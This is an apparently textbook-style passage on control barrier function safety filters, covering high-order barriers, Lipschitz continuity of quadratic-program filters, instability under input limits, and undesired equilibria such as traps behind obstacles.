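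The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues gives a more general recipe. The engineer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and defines $h$ for each state as the smallest margin that would occur if the manoeuvre started there. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² is closest to the wall when it stops, so the recipe reproduces $d - v^2/10$. Under some smoothness conditions, the result is always a valid barrier function and the filter always permits the manoeuvre. Without a formula for $h$, though, the filter has to approximate its gradient numerically, which takes a lot of computation for systems with many state variables. A computer can also search for a polynomial $h$, but the resulting safe set may be smaller than necessary.

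The backup method, which Kim and colleagues tested in the hallway, also starts from a manoeuvre. It uses a small terminal safe set, as predictive filters do, called the backup set. It enlarges this set by adding every state from which the backup controller can reach it within $T$ seconds without breaking a constraint or an input limit. If the backup set consists of cars at rest in front of the wall, and cars brake at 5 m/s², the enlarged set includes cars travelling at up to 10 m/s for $T = 2$ seconds and up to 20 m/s for $T = 4$, provided they have enough room to stop. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) states that, with suitable choices of $\alpha$, the quadratic program has a solution everywhere in the enlarged set, even if the original $h$ is not a control barrier function.

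That guarantee depends on the backup set being invariant, and Gacsi and colleagues criticise earlier work for often assuming this from physical intuition without checking it. They study a car braking with its left and right wheels on surfaces of different grip. Braking each side as hard as its grip allows can spin the car, while braking both sides equally lengthens the stopping distance. Their filter permits some rotation and sideways slip but keeps both within bounds. They make the backup set provably invariant by keeping it small enough that the backup controller never reaches its limits inside it. The method needs an operating point at which the controls are not already at their limits, which for this car means the driver must steer slowly. The evidence so far comes from simulation.

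### Constraints that the action reaches only later

The simpler choice of $h = d$, which leaves out the stopping distance, does not work because the rate of change of $d$ is $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration. The barrier condition becomes $-v + \alpha(d) \ge 0$, and braking cannot change whether it holds at a given moment. The acceleration appears only after differentiating $d$ twice, so engineers say that the constraint has relative degree two. Most position limits on machines driven by forces also have relative degree two.

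Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, solve this with a chain of functions. For the car and linear choices of $\alpha$ with a constant $k$:

$$\psi_0 = d, \qquad \psi_1 = \frac{d\psi_0}{dt} + k\psi_0 = kd - v, \qquad \psi_2 = \frac{d\psi_1}{dt} + k\psi_1 = k^2 d - 2kv - u$$

The filter enforces $\psi_2 \ge 0$, a condition that depends on the action. By the same argument as for an ordinary barrier, this keeps $\psi_1$ non-negative, which then keeps $d$ non-negative. Constraints of higher degree need a longer chain of these functions.

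The car has to start with both $d \ge 0$ and $\psi_1 \ge 0$. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) stresses that the guarantee covers only the states that satisfy every condition in the chain before the last. With $k = 1$, a car at 20 m/s qualifies if it is at least 20 m from the wall, but at 20 m the filter would need to brake at 20 m/s², four times what the brakes can deliver. With $k = 0.25$, the required braking never exceeds 5 m/s² as long as the car stays at or below 20 m/s, but a car at 20 m/s must start at least 80 m away, twice the true stopping distance. The chain makes it easy to write down a barrier, but it doesn't by itself account for input limits.

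Xiao and Belta deal with this conflict by tuning. Their simulated car approaches a slower one from 100 m behind, at 20 m/s, and must stay at least 10 m away with braking limited to 0.4 times gravity. They scale down the functions in the chain until the required braking stays within that limit, and leave the limit itself out of the program. This worked for the runs they report, but the results depended heavily on the choice of functions. After 20 seconds, the car was within a millimetre of the minimum distance when the functions were linear, but still 13 m beyond it when they were quadratic.

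The construction also assumes that the action influences the same link of the chain in every state. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) describes a system in which this influence is proportional to a state variable. When that variable is zero, the influence vanishes and Xiao and Belta's method does not apply. Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas (2021), in *High-order Barrier Functions*, relax the requirement by modifying the constraint function so that the relative degree may vary within the safe region. They also prove that if a disturbance pushes the system out of a bounded safe set, the system moves back towards it, provided the last condition in the chain also holds in a region around the set.

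### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires a valid $h$, meaning that in every safe state the system's actual actuators can produce an admissible action. It also requires an exact model, because the filter uses $f$ and $g$ to compute how fast $h$ changes. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop, and a filter built for 5 m/s² would let it get too close. The theorem also assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, whereas a computer holds each action until its next calculation. A later section covers what happens when these assumptions fail.

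The system must also start inside the safe set. The car in the last row of the table, 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, is outside it. As shown earlier, a barrier makes the safe set attract nearby states, but only if admissible actions also exist outside the set. That condition fails for this car, which would have to brake at 7.5 m/s², more than its limit.

When all of this holds, the filter reduces the violation rate to zero, because the system never leaves the safe set and every state in that set satisfies the constraint.

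## Lipschitz continuity: what it guarantees and what it leaves open

The invariance theorem in the last section requires the executed action to be Lipschitz continuous in the state. A simple fact about projections seems to guarantee both this continuity and stability. *Controlled Agentic AI Systems*, the 2026 simulation study, relies on this kind of argument.

Projection onto a fixed, convex, closed set (one that includes its own boundary) is non-expansive, meaning it never moves two proposals further apart. With a speed limit of 2 m/s, proposals of 1.5 and 3 m/s become 1.5 and 2 m/s, and the gap between them shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s.

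The proof is short. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the admissible actions closest to the proposals $d_1$ and $d_2$. Seen from $p_1$, the directions to $d_1$ and to any other admissible action are at least 90° apart. Otherwise a small step from $p_1$ towards that other action, which convexity permits, would end closer to $d_1$. The same holds at $p_2$, so

$$(d_1-p_1)\cdot(p_2-p_1)\le 0, \qquad (d_2-p_2)\cdot(p_1-p_2)\le 0$$

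Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

$$\lVert p_1-p_2\rVert^2 \le (d_1-d_2)\cdot(p_1-p_2) \le \lVert d_1-d_2\rVert\,\lVert p_1-p_2\rVert$$

and dividing by $\lVert p_1-p_2\rVert$ completes the proof.

Convexity is essential here. In the earlier pillar example, the robot has to steer at least 10° to either side, so proposals of 1° left and 1° right become 10° left and 10° right, and the gap between them grows from 2° to 20°.

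The result compares two proposals made in the same state. In a running loop the state also changes, and the result does not show that the executed action changes gradually with the state or that the closed loop is stable.

### When the admissible set moves with the state

Suppose the robot's action is its speed $u$, and $s$ is its clearance from a shelf. With the barrier $h = s$ and $\alpha(h) = 100h$, the condition from the last section becomes $u \le 100s$. The policy always proposes 2 m/s. The robot therefore drives at 2 m/s until it is 2 cm from the shelf, then slows, reaching 1 m/s when it is 1 cm away.

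The policy's proposals are constant, and in each state the filter is non-expansive. Even so, the executed speed has slope 100 in $s$, so a 1 mm error in the measured clearance changes it by 0.1 m/s. The slope comes entirely from the movement of the admissible set. For any two states $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\lVert F(d_1,x_1)-F(d_2,x_2)\rVert \le \lVert d_1-d_2\rVert + \lVert F(d_2,x_1)-F(d_2,x_2)\rVert$$

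Non-expansiveness gives the first term on the right but does not limit the second, which is how far the filter's output for the same proposal moves when the state changes. With $\alpha(h) = h$ the slope would be only 1, but the robot would have to start slowing down 2 m from the shelf.

A gate with the same cap has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it executes 2 m/s down to a clearance of 2 cm and then cuts the speed to zero. A projection can also jump if the set it projects onto changes abruptly. If a zone with a 0.5 m/s limit begins at a line on the warehouse floor, the executed speed drops from 2 to 0.5 m/s at the line.

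Such jumps can occur even when the formulas are smooth. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) repeats an example from Morris, Powell and Ames (2015). The action $u$ is a single number, the policy always proposes 2, and the constraint is $xu \le 0$. When $x$ is negative, every non-negative action is admissible, so the filter passes the proposal. When $x$ is positive, only zero and negative actions are admissible, so the filter executes 0. The executed action therefore jumps from 2 to 0 as $x$ rises past zero, although $xu$ is infinitely differentiable.

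### When a quadratic program gives a Lipschitz action

At $x = 0$ the constraint in that example becomes $0 \le 0$, which every action satisfies but none satisfies with a margin. Strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition, excludes such states by requiring that some action satisfy all the constraints with a margin at once. A strict control barrier function requires this only for its own constraint.

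Mestres and colleagues work out what this and related conditions guarantee. The table gives their main results for filters that minimise the squared distance to the proposal, assuming a smooth policy, smooth dynamics and convex constraints that vary smoothly with the state. "Locally Lipschitz" means that the action has a finite Lipschitz constant around each state, which may vary from state to state.

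| What holds in the state | Executed action near it | Motion starting from it |
|---|---|---|
| Some action is admissible, but none strictly | May jump or grow without limit | May not exist |
| Some action is strictly admissible | Continuous, but perhaps not locally Lipschitz | Exists, but may not be unique |
| The same, with a one-dimensional action and linear constraints | Locally Lipschitz | Exists and is unique for at least a short time |
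| The active constraints are linearly independent | Locally Lipschitz | Exists and is unique for at least a short time |

A constraint is active if the executed action satisfies it with equality. Active constraints are linearly independent if none of their gradients with respect to the action is a linear combination of the others. Checking linear independence requires knowing the executed action. Strict feasibility is easier to check because, for linear constraints, an engineer can test it with a small linear program before solving the filter's own problem.

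These conditions are sufficient, but a filter can fail them and still behave well. Once the program includes the brake limit of 5 m/s², the stopping-distance filter from the last section fails strict feasibility, because full braking is the only admissible action at the edge of the safe set. The filter's braking still increases without a jump as the car approaches that edge.

With a single barrier and no input limits, the closed formula shows directly where trouble can arise. Recall that $\eta$ is the value of the barrier condition at the proposed action, and $q = g^\top\nabla h$ measures how strongly the action influences the barrier. When $\eta$ is negative, the size of the correction is

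$$\lVert u^*-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert = \frac{|\eta|}{\lVert q\rVert}$$

For $\eta = -1$, the correction is 10 if $\lVert q \rVert = 0.1$ and 100 if $\lVert q \rVert = 0.01$. The filter is therefore locally Lipschitz only if $\lVert q \rVert$ stays away from zero wherever a correction is needed, or if $\eta$ approaches zero fast enough to compensate.

In the car example, $\lVert q \rVert = v/5$, which shrinks as the car slows. $\eta$ shrinks too, so the correction stays bounded, but the filter becomes more sensitive to the distance to the wall because its limit on acceleration has slope $5/v$ in that distance. A 1 cm error in the distance changes the limit by 0.0025 m/s² at 20 m/s and by 0.5 m/s² at 0.1 m/s.

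The correction can also grow without bound near a state that needs no correction. Mestres and colleagues give an example with two state variables in which the policy proposes an action of zero. Zero is admissible at the state $(1, 0)$, but the filter has to apply an action of about −100 at $(1, 0.1)$ and about −10,000 at $(1, 0.01)$. All three states have an admissible action, so checking only that one exists would not reveal the problem.

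Ames and colleagues proved in 2016 that a program with two constraints, a barrier condition and a Lyapunov condition, gives a locally Lipschitz action. The Lyapunov condition requires the system to approach its goal at a certain rate, but the program can fall short of that rate for a penalty. The variable that measures the shortfall appears only in the Lyapunov condition, so the two constraints are linearly independent wherever the action influences the barrier. The proof depends on this independence. The same variable also removes the guarantee of convergence, because it lets the program give up progress towards the goal when that conflicts with safety. Ames and colleagues add that Lipschitz continuity is "not currently assured" once the program includes limits on the input.

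### Robinson's counterexample

In 1982, S. M. Robinson published a quadratic program that looks entirely harmless but has a solution that is not locally Lipschitz. There are two state variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and four action components. The program minimises $\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2$ subject to

$$u_3-u_2\ge 1,\qquad u_3+u_2\ge 1,\qquad u_3-u_1\ge 1,\qquad u_3+u_1+x_1u_4\ge 1+x_2$$

The objective is strongly convex, the constraints are linear in the action and smooth in the state, and every state has an action that strictly satisfies all of them. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both zero, the solution is $(0, 0, 1, 0)$.

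When $x_1$ is small and positive, raising $x_2$ slightly above zero tightens the last constraint. Raising $u_1$ and $u_3$ together would satisfy the tighter constraint, but it would increase the quadratic objective immediately because $u_3$ is already 1. Moving $u_4$ away from zero barely increases the objective at first, so the program changes only $u_4$. Because the constraint multiplies $u_4$ by the small number $x_1$, $u_4$ has to rise to $x_2/x_1$. Once $x_2$ exceeds $x_1^2/2$, the program changes the other components as well.

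The states $(s, 0)$ and $(s, s^2/2)$ are $s^2/2$ apart, and their values of $u_4$ differ by $s/2$, so the ratio of the change in action to the change in state is $1/s$. At $s = 0.1$ the action changes 10 times as much as the state, and at $s = 0.01$ it changes 100 times as much, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds near the origin. This happens because the constraint gradients lose linear independence at the origin, where all four constraints are active but none depends on $u_4$, which leaves four gradients in a three-dimensional space.

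The solution is still continuous, and Mestres and colleagues show that it has a weaker property, which they call point-Lipschitz. Near the origin, the action at any state differs from the action at the origin by at most a constant times the distance between the two states. The ratio of the difference in action to the distance grows without bound only between two other states that are both close to the origin. Some optimisation texts also call this weaker property Lipschitz, and Mestres and colleagues trace a confusion in the literature to this double use. An engineer who relies on the guarantee in such a text may have a weaker property than the invariance theorem requires.

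### What the continuity is for

If the executed action is continuous, the equation of motion has a solution from each starting state, at least for a short time. If the action is also locally Lipschitz continuous, that solution is unique. The usual proof of forward invariance relies on Nagumo's theorem, which assumes a unique solution.

Mestres and colleagues use Robinson's program to show what can happen otherwise. Let $x_1$ grow at the constant rate ½ and let $x_2$ grow at the rate $u_4$. The safe set is $x_2 \le 0$. On its edge $u_4$ is zero, so the motion runs along the edge, as Nagumo's condition requires. From the origin the equation nevertheless has two solutions:

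$$\left(\tfrac12 t,\ 0\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\tfrac12 t,\ \tfrac18 t^2\right)$$

After four seconds, the first has reached $(2, 0)$, on the edge of the safe set, and the second has reached $(2, 2)$, well outside it. The filter is deterministic and satisfies its constraint at every point of the safe set, but the model does not determine whether the system stays safe.

A stronger barrier condition removes the problem without Lipschitz continuity. If the condition also holds in a region just outside the safe set, and the closed loop is continuous, then every solution that starts in the set stays there, even if solutions are not unique. Robinson's example does not meet this stronger condition, because $u_4$ is positive just outside the set and pushes the state further out.

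A filter can be safe without being Lipschitz continuous, but its engineer then needs a different proof of safety. For example, one controller leaves the motion unchanged inside a convex set and, at the boundary, removes only the part that points outward. Its output jumps at the boundary, yet the motion exists, is unique and stays in the set.

### Limiting how fast the input can change

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, try to enforce gradual inputs by design. Their first example is a vehicle steering around a circular obstacle. When the vehicle points straight at the obstacle's centre, steering has no immediate influence on the barrier. At 2 m/s and 3 m from the centre, the influence is about 3.1 when the vehicle points 15° to one side, but only 0.2 at 1°. The correction formula divides by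 this influence, so the steering command can change very rapidly.

In their method, the quadratic program no longer sets the vehicle's input directly. It chooses a command $\nu$, and the executed input $u_f$ follows the command with a lag:

$$\frac{du_f}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau}(\nu-u_f)$$

A larger $\tau$ makes the input smoother but slower to respond. Since the program can no longer change the executed input at once, the safety constraint needs one more link in the chain of barrier functions, just as a position constraint does when the action is an acceleration. Two further barriers keep $u_f$ between its limits, and these also restrict its speed:

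$$-k(u_f-u_{\min}) \le \frac{du_f}{dt} \le k(u_{\max}-u_f)$$

With limits of −5 and 5 and $k = 1$ per second, the input can never change by more than 10 per second.

This makes the input Lipschitz in *time*, which protects motors and brakes from abrupt commands. The invariance theorem requires a controller that is Lipschitz in the *state*. Liu and colleagues assume that the command $\nu$ already is, and that some command always satisfies all the constraints together. Because a quadratic program computes $\nu$, the questions about the original filter also apply to that program.

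In the simulation, the vehicle starts 3 m from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 1 m, moving at 2 m/s and pointing 15° to one side. Both the new method and an ordinary high-order barrier brought the vehicle safely to its target, and the new method gave smoother inputs. A third method, which penalised differences between consecutive inputs, barely made them smoother and reached a point where its optimisation problem had no solution. This third method worked when the vehicle started at 30° instead. The test had only one vehicle and one obstacle, and the new method has many parameters that engineers typically tune by hand.

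### A Lipschitz filter with a diverging state

Suppose an action is locally Lipschitz in the state and always admissible. The closed loop can still be unstable. Consider a system whose state doubles at every step unless the action counteracts it:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t+u_t$$

The policy $u = -1.5x$ turns the system into $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t$, which converges to zero from every starting state. A filter then projects $u$ onto the interval from −1 to 1. This set is closed, convex and the same in every state, so none of the earlier complications arise. The filter is non-expansive, and the executed action has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, the same as the policy's.

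| Step | Start at 0.9: state | Executed action | Start at 1.1: state | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | −1 | 1.1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −1 | 1.2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.4 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.45 | 1.8 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.15 | −0.225 | 2.6 | −1 |

From 0.9 the system recovers. From 1.1 it diverges, although every executed action is admissible and the violation rate for the action constraint is zero. (From exactly 1 it stays at 1, an equilibrium that the filter has created; the next section takes up such equilibria.)

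In the first step, the policy proposes −1.35 from 0.9 and −1.65 from 1.1, and the filter changes both to −1. This reduces the gap between the proposals from 0.3 to zero, as the theorem allows. But the policy stabilises the system by pushing harder when the state is further from zero, and the filter has removed that difference. The gap between the two states therefore doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, whereas it would have halved without the filter.

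The filter caused the instability only if the engineer chose the limit. In that case, the unfiltered policy would have recovered from 1.1, so the limit destabilised a stable system. If the limit exists because the motor cannot deliver more than 1, no controller could have recovered from 1.1, because even the strongest available correction leads to 1.2.

### From bounded corrections to bounded states

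Lipschitz constants can prove stability, but only if they are small. Suppose the next state changes by at most $L_x$ times a change in the present state and at most $L_a$ times a change in the action, and the executed action has Lipschitz constant $L_F$. The closed loop's constant is then at most

$$L_x+L_aL_F$$

If this sum is below 1, any two trajectories approach each other, a property called contraction. In the example the sum is $2 + 1 \cdot 1.5 = 3.5$. It is also 3.5 for the unfiltered loop, even though that loop halves the state at every step, because the sum does not account for the action counteracting the doubling. The test is useful mainly for systems that would settle down without control. In *Exponential Stability of Parametric Optimization-Based Controllers via Lur'e Contractivity*, Davydov and Bullo (2024) use strict feasibility to show that the controller is continuous, so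 that the closed loop is well defined, and use a separate contraction analysis to show stability.

Another route treats the filter's correction $e_t = u_t - \pi(x_t)$ as an outside disturbance of the nominal loop. In the example this gives

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t+e_t$$

If the correction never exceeds 0.2 in either direction, the state converges to the range from −0.4 to 0.4. Engineers call this input-to-state stability, meaning that bounded disturbances produce bounded states. It doesn't guarantee convergence to zero, since a constant correction of 0.2 holds the state at 0.4. The argument also requires a bound on the *correction*, and bounding the executed action isn't enough. In the diverging run, the executed action is always −1, but the corrections grow with the state, from 0.65 to 0.8, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.9.

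To recover convergence, the filter has to bring the system back to a region where it no longer needs to intervene. Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler (2024), in *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*, build this requirement into the quadratic program. Inside the safe set, they define a smaller nominal region that the existing controller never leaves and where the filter passes every action unchanged. Between this region and the edge of the safe set, the program must satisfy both the barrier condition and a second condition that a Lyapunov-like function decreases at a positive rate. Every trajectory that starts in the safe set then reaches the nominal region in finite time, and the original controller takes over with its stability intact.

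The engineer must find a barrier and a Lyapunov-like function such that, in every state between the two boundaries, some permitted action satisfies the conditions of both. The search is done by computer and requires polynomial equations of motion. It worked in a numerical simulation of a three-phase power converter with limits on voltage, current and input. Tan and colleagues also let the engineer reserve a region where the filter leaves the nominal control unchanged. They prove that their filtered control is locally Lipschitz, but they do not require the system to return to that region.

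The doubling system can be divided into regions in the same way. For states between −⅔ and ⅔, the policy proposes actions between −1 and 1, so the filter changes nothing and the state halves at each step. Between ⅔ and 1, an action of −1 still brings the state closer to zero, and an action of 1 does the same between −1 and −⅔. From 1 upwards, no admissible action reduces the state, so the safe set must end before 1.

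## How a filter can trap or destabilise a single agent

In the last section, a filter that capped the action at 1 gave the doubling system a new resting state at 1. This state is called an undesired equilibrium, since it is away from the system's goal and exists only because of the filter. The slightest disturbance would make the doubling system leave this state, but other undesired equilibria attract the system, so the agent returns to them after every small disturbance.

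Mestres and colleagues, in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025), study this problem for one agent and one barrier. Their nominal controller brings the system to the goal from every starting state, the goal lies strictly inside the safe set, and actions have no upper limit. The filter is the barrier-based quadratic program described earlier.

The filter does not change the proposed action near a goal that is strictly inside the safe set. When the system is at rest, $h$ does not change, so the barrier condition reduces to $\alpha(h) \ge 0$, and $\alpha(h)$ is positive strictly inside the safe set. The proposed action therefore satisfies the condition with a margin at the goal and in some region around it. The goal keeps the asymptotic stability it had under the nominal controller, but the filter can cause problems further away.

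### Where the filter's push cancels the nominal motion

Suppose the agent is at rest while the filter is correcting its action. When the filter corrects an action, it satisfies the barrier condition with equality, so the rate of change of $h$ plus $\alpha(h)$ is zero. At rest, $h$ is not changing, so $\alpha(h) = 0$ and therefore $h = 0$. Every undesired equilibrium therefore lies on the edge of the safe set.

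Write $\tilde f(x) = f(x) + g(x)\,u_{\text{nom}}(x)$ for the nominal motion. The filter's correction can push the state only in the direction $g g^\top \nabla h$. Mestres and colleagues prove that a state $x^*$ other than the goal is an equilibrium exactly when

$$h(x^*) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde f(x^*) = -\mu\, g g^\top \nabla h(x^*) \quad\text{for some } \mu > 0$$

If the action is the agent's velocity, $g$ is the identity, and the test is met when the nominal velocity points into the forbidden region at a right angle to its edge. If the velocity pointed even slightly to one side, the filter would remove only the inward part and the agent would slide along the edge.

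### A disc in the way

Suppose an agent moves in the plane, its action is its velocity, and its goal is the origin. A disc of radius 1 centred at $(3, 0)$ is forbidden. At position $x$, the nominal velocity is $-x$, which points straight at the goal.

Two points on the disc solve the equations, $(4, 0)$ with $\mu = 2$ and $(2, 0)$ with $\mu = -1$. The agent stops at $(4, 0)$, which is directly behind the disc as seen from the goal. The point $(2, 0)$ fails the test because the nominal velocity there points away from the disc, so the agent drives on to the goal.

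To see whether it stays there, take the more general nominal velocity $(-k_1x_1, -k_2x_2)$ and describe a point on the disc by its angle $\theta$, so that $x = (3+\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Behind the disc, the filter removes the inward part of the velocity and leaves the part along the edge:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = k_1(3+\cos\theta)\sin\theta - k_2\sin\theta\cos\theta = \sin\theta\,\bigl[3k_1-(k_2-k_1)\cos\theta\bigr]$$

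Close to $(4, 0)$, where $\theta$ is small, this becomes

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx (4k_1-k_2)\,\theta$$

The policy's two terms push the agent in opposite directions around the disc. The first pulls it towards the goal at a speed of about $4k_1$, and because the edge is tilted by $\theta$, $4k_1\theta$ of that speed carries the agent around the disc. The agent is also a distance $\theta$ off the axis, so the second term pulls it back at a speed of $k_2\theta$.

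With the velocity $-x$, both gains are 1 and the factor is 3, so a nudge of 1° grows to about 20° within a second. The agent then slides around the disc and reaches the goal. With the velocity $(-x_1, -5x_2)$, the factor is −1, so the point attracts. The square bracket is now zero at $\cos\theta = \tfrac34$, about 41° to either side, which adds two saddles, equilibria that attract along one direction and repel along another. An agent on the disc within 41° of the axis slides back to $(4, 0)$, and an agent beyond 41° slides around to the front.

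| Nominal velocity | $4k_1-k_2$ | Undesired equilibria | Starts that never reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-x_1, -x_2)$ | 3 | A saddle at $(4, 0)$ | Only those on the axis behind the disc |
| $(-x_1, -5x_2)$ | −1 | A stable point at $(4, 0)$ and two saddles | A wide region behind the disc |
| $(-5x_1, -x_2)$ | 19 | A saddle at $(4, 0)$ | Only those on the axis behind the disc |

The region in the second row is much wider than the disc because this policy removes sideways offsets long before the agent reaches the disc. From $(8, 2)$, the nominal path comes within 0.06 of the axis by $x_1 = 4$. If the filter intervenes only very close to the disc, any agent that starts at $x_1 = 8$ with a sideways offset of less than about 29 ends up at $(4, 0)$.

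All three policies reach the goal from every starting point without the filter. With the filter, none of them enters the disc if it starts outside, so comparing their violation rates would show no difference.

An obstacle with a flatter edge also traps more easily. For a disc of radius $r$ centred at distance $d$ from the goal, the factor becomes $k_1(d+r)/r - k_2$. On a flat wall the first term vanishes, and any sideways correction creates a stable trap. The warehouse robot in front of its wide shelf is in this position, and only a jolt large enough to carry it past the end of the shelf would free it.

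### How many such points there are

Mestres and colleagues prove that the pattern in the table holds for any bounded, connected forbidden region in the plane whose undesired equilibria are all either asymptotically stable or saddles. The number of undesired equilibria is odd, $2l-1$, and $l$ of them are saddles. In the proof, the paths that lead into the saddles divide the area around the forbidden region into $l$ parts, each with exactly one stable equilibrium. One of these equilibria is the goal, and the other $l-1$ are traps.

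If the *safe* set is bounded, like a walled room, the number of unwanted equilibria is even and half of them are saddles. There may be none, but a convex room does not guarantee this. In one of the paper's examples, the room is a disc of radius $\sqrt{10}$ around $(0, 2)$, the action is again the velocity, and the nominal velocity is $(-5x_1+8x_2,\ -2x_1+3x_2)$. At $(3, 3)$ on the wall, this velocity is $(9, 3)$, which points straight out of the room. The nominal route from there to the goal leaves the room before coming back in, so the filter blocks it and the agent settles at $(3, 3)$.

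Stable traps were already known to exist in a related design, which uses quadratic programs that combine a barrier condition with a Lyapunov condition. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) found that these traps can appear even for linear systems with a single convex forbidden region.

A system with less control over its motion can have fewer traps. For a linear system in the plane with only one action component and an elliptical obstacle, Mestres and colleagues find exactly one undesired equilibrium, always a saddle, if the barrier is valid. This result depends on the obstacle's shape. They also construct a U-shaped obstacle and a system with one action component for which every stabilising linear policy leaves a stable trap on the inner wall. Adjusting the linear policy's gains cannot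 remove that trap, although a nonlinear policy might.

### Limit cycles and unbounded trajectories

In three dimensions, the filtered system can also circle forever. Mestres and colleagues place a forbidden ball of radius 1 at $(2, 0, 0)$. The nominal motion shrinks $x_1$ at a rate of 1 and the other two coordinates at a rate of 6, while rotating those two about the $x_1$ axis at one radian per second. A slice through the axis looks like the disc example with a stable trap. The slice's two saddles form a ring on the back of the ball, and the rotation carries the agent around this ring once every 6.3 seconds. The ring repels along the surface, so noise would end this particular cycle by pushing the agent either to the trap at $(3, 0, 0)$ or around the ball to the goal.

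In two dimensions, an engineer can rule out limit cycles by choosing $\alpha(h) = ah$ with a large enough $a$, as long as the forbidden region has finitely many pieces. Every bounded trajectory in the safe set then converges to an equilibrium.

Unbounded trajectories need a different mechanism. Consider the system

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1+x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = u$$

The first variable, $x_1$, grows by itself, and the action can restrain it only through the second, $x_2$. The policy $u = -4x_1-3x_2$ brings the state to the origin from any starting point. From $(2, 0)$, it drives $x_2$ down to about −2.9, which reverses the growth of $x_1$. Under the constraint $x_2 \ge -1$, however, $x_1$ grows at a rate of at least $x_1 - 1$ whenever it is above 1. It therefore goes to infinity, much as the saturated doubling system did, even though the agent never violates the constraint.

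Starting from $(2, 0)$, the state diverges under every safe controller, so the constraint causes the divergence and a better filter would not prevent it. Mestres and colleagues give general conditions for this kind of divergence. For any linear system with fewer action components than state variables, some half-space constraint causes it under every safe controller. Their conditions never hold when the action can influence every state variable independently.

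Unbounded trajectories are easier to prevent when the obstacle is bounded. With a linear $\alpha$, for any bounded region of starting states, the engineer can make the slope steep enough to keep all trajectories from that region bounded, though they may still end in a trap.

### Why retuning the barrier leaves the traps in place

A steeper $\alpha$ can prevent cycles in the plane and keep trajectories bounded, but Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024) prove in *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability from the Choice of Control Barrier* that neither a steeper $\alpha$ nor a different barrier function for the same safe set removes undesired equilibria.

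Two barriers for the same safe set are both zero on its edge, and their gradients there point in the same direction and differ only in length. The term $\alpha(h)$ is also zero on the edge. The barrier condition therefore becomes

$$\nabla h\cdot(f+gu) \ge 0$$

which permits the same actions for every barrier and every $\alpha$. The filter picks the same action from them, so the motion on the edge is the same, including any equilibria and limit cycles. The result also covers several obstacles that do not touch.

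At an undesired equilibrium, $\alpha$ affects stability only through how fast the agent approaches the edge. The factor $4k_1 - k_2$ from the disc example does not contain $\alpha$. Chen and colleagues show that the remaining directions behave the same way for all barriers in an equivalence class. Multiplying a barrier by a smooth positive function, or reshaping it with a smooth increasing one, gives an equivalent barrier as long as the result is still valid.

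Retuning can, however, change which starting points lead to the trap. Chen and colleagues simulated a disc centred at $(2, 0)$ with the nominal velocity $(-x_1, -5x_2)$, where the stable trap is at $(3, 0)$. They compared $\alpha(h) = h$ with $\alpha(h) = 10h$ for two equivalent barriers. For one barrier, the steeper function enlarged the set of starting points that reach the goal, but for the other it shrank that set. They conclude only that the dependence is complicated and leave it for future work.

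### The topological obstruction

If the forbidden region is bounded and the feedback is continuous, at least one starting state has to fail. Suppose that some continuous feedback law brought every start outside the disc to the goal without entering the disc. Each point on a large circle around both the disc and the goal would then follow its own trajectory to the goal. If each start has a unique trajectory, neighbouring points stay close over any finite time, so the circle remains a closed loop as it moves. After long enough, the whole loop lies in a tiny region around the goal.

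But a loop that surrounds the disc cannot shrink to a point beside it without crossing the disc, just as a rubber band around a pillar cannot come off sideways. So there must be at least one starting point from which the agent fails to reach the goal. In three dimensions, a loop can slip off a ball but a sphere enclosing the ball cannot, so the same argument works with a sphere in place of the loop.

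Mestres and colleagues take this result from Koditschek's 1987 work on robot navigation. It applies as much to a controller designed from scratch as to a filtered one. It also limits the method of Schneeberger and colleagues from the last section, which brings the system from any starting state in the safe set to the region of a stable nominal controller. If the filtered feedback is continuous, the safe set in that method cannot surround an obstacle.

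The failing starts need not be numerous. If the only undesired equilibrium in the plane is a saddle, and the engineer has ruled out cycles and unbounded trajectories, the failing starts form a curve with no area, like the axis behind the disc. A simulation with random starts would almost surely miss this curve. This is the best outcome available according to *Safe Policy Optimization*, and an engineer can realistically aim for it.

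### Changing the policy or the safe set

In the third row of the table, swapping the policy's two gains removes the stable trap. The unfiltered system still settles at a rate of 1 in one direction and 5 in the other. Mestres and colleagues show that for a linear system in the plane with two action components and a round obstacle, any pair of settling rates can be achieved both by a policy that creates a stable trap and by one that leaves only a saddle. The settling rates of the unfiltered system are therefore not enough to tell whether adding the filter will create a stable trap.

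This remedy requires the engineer to know where the obstacle is when designing the policy, which removes much of the appeal of a separate filter. It is also hard to apply to a policy that someone else has trained.

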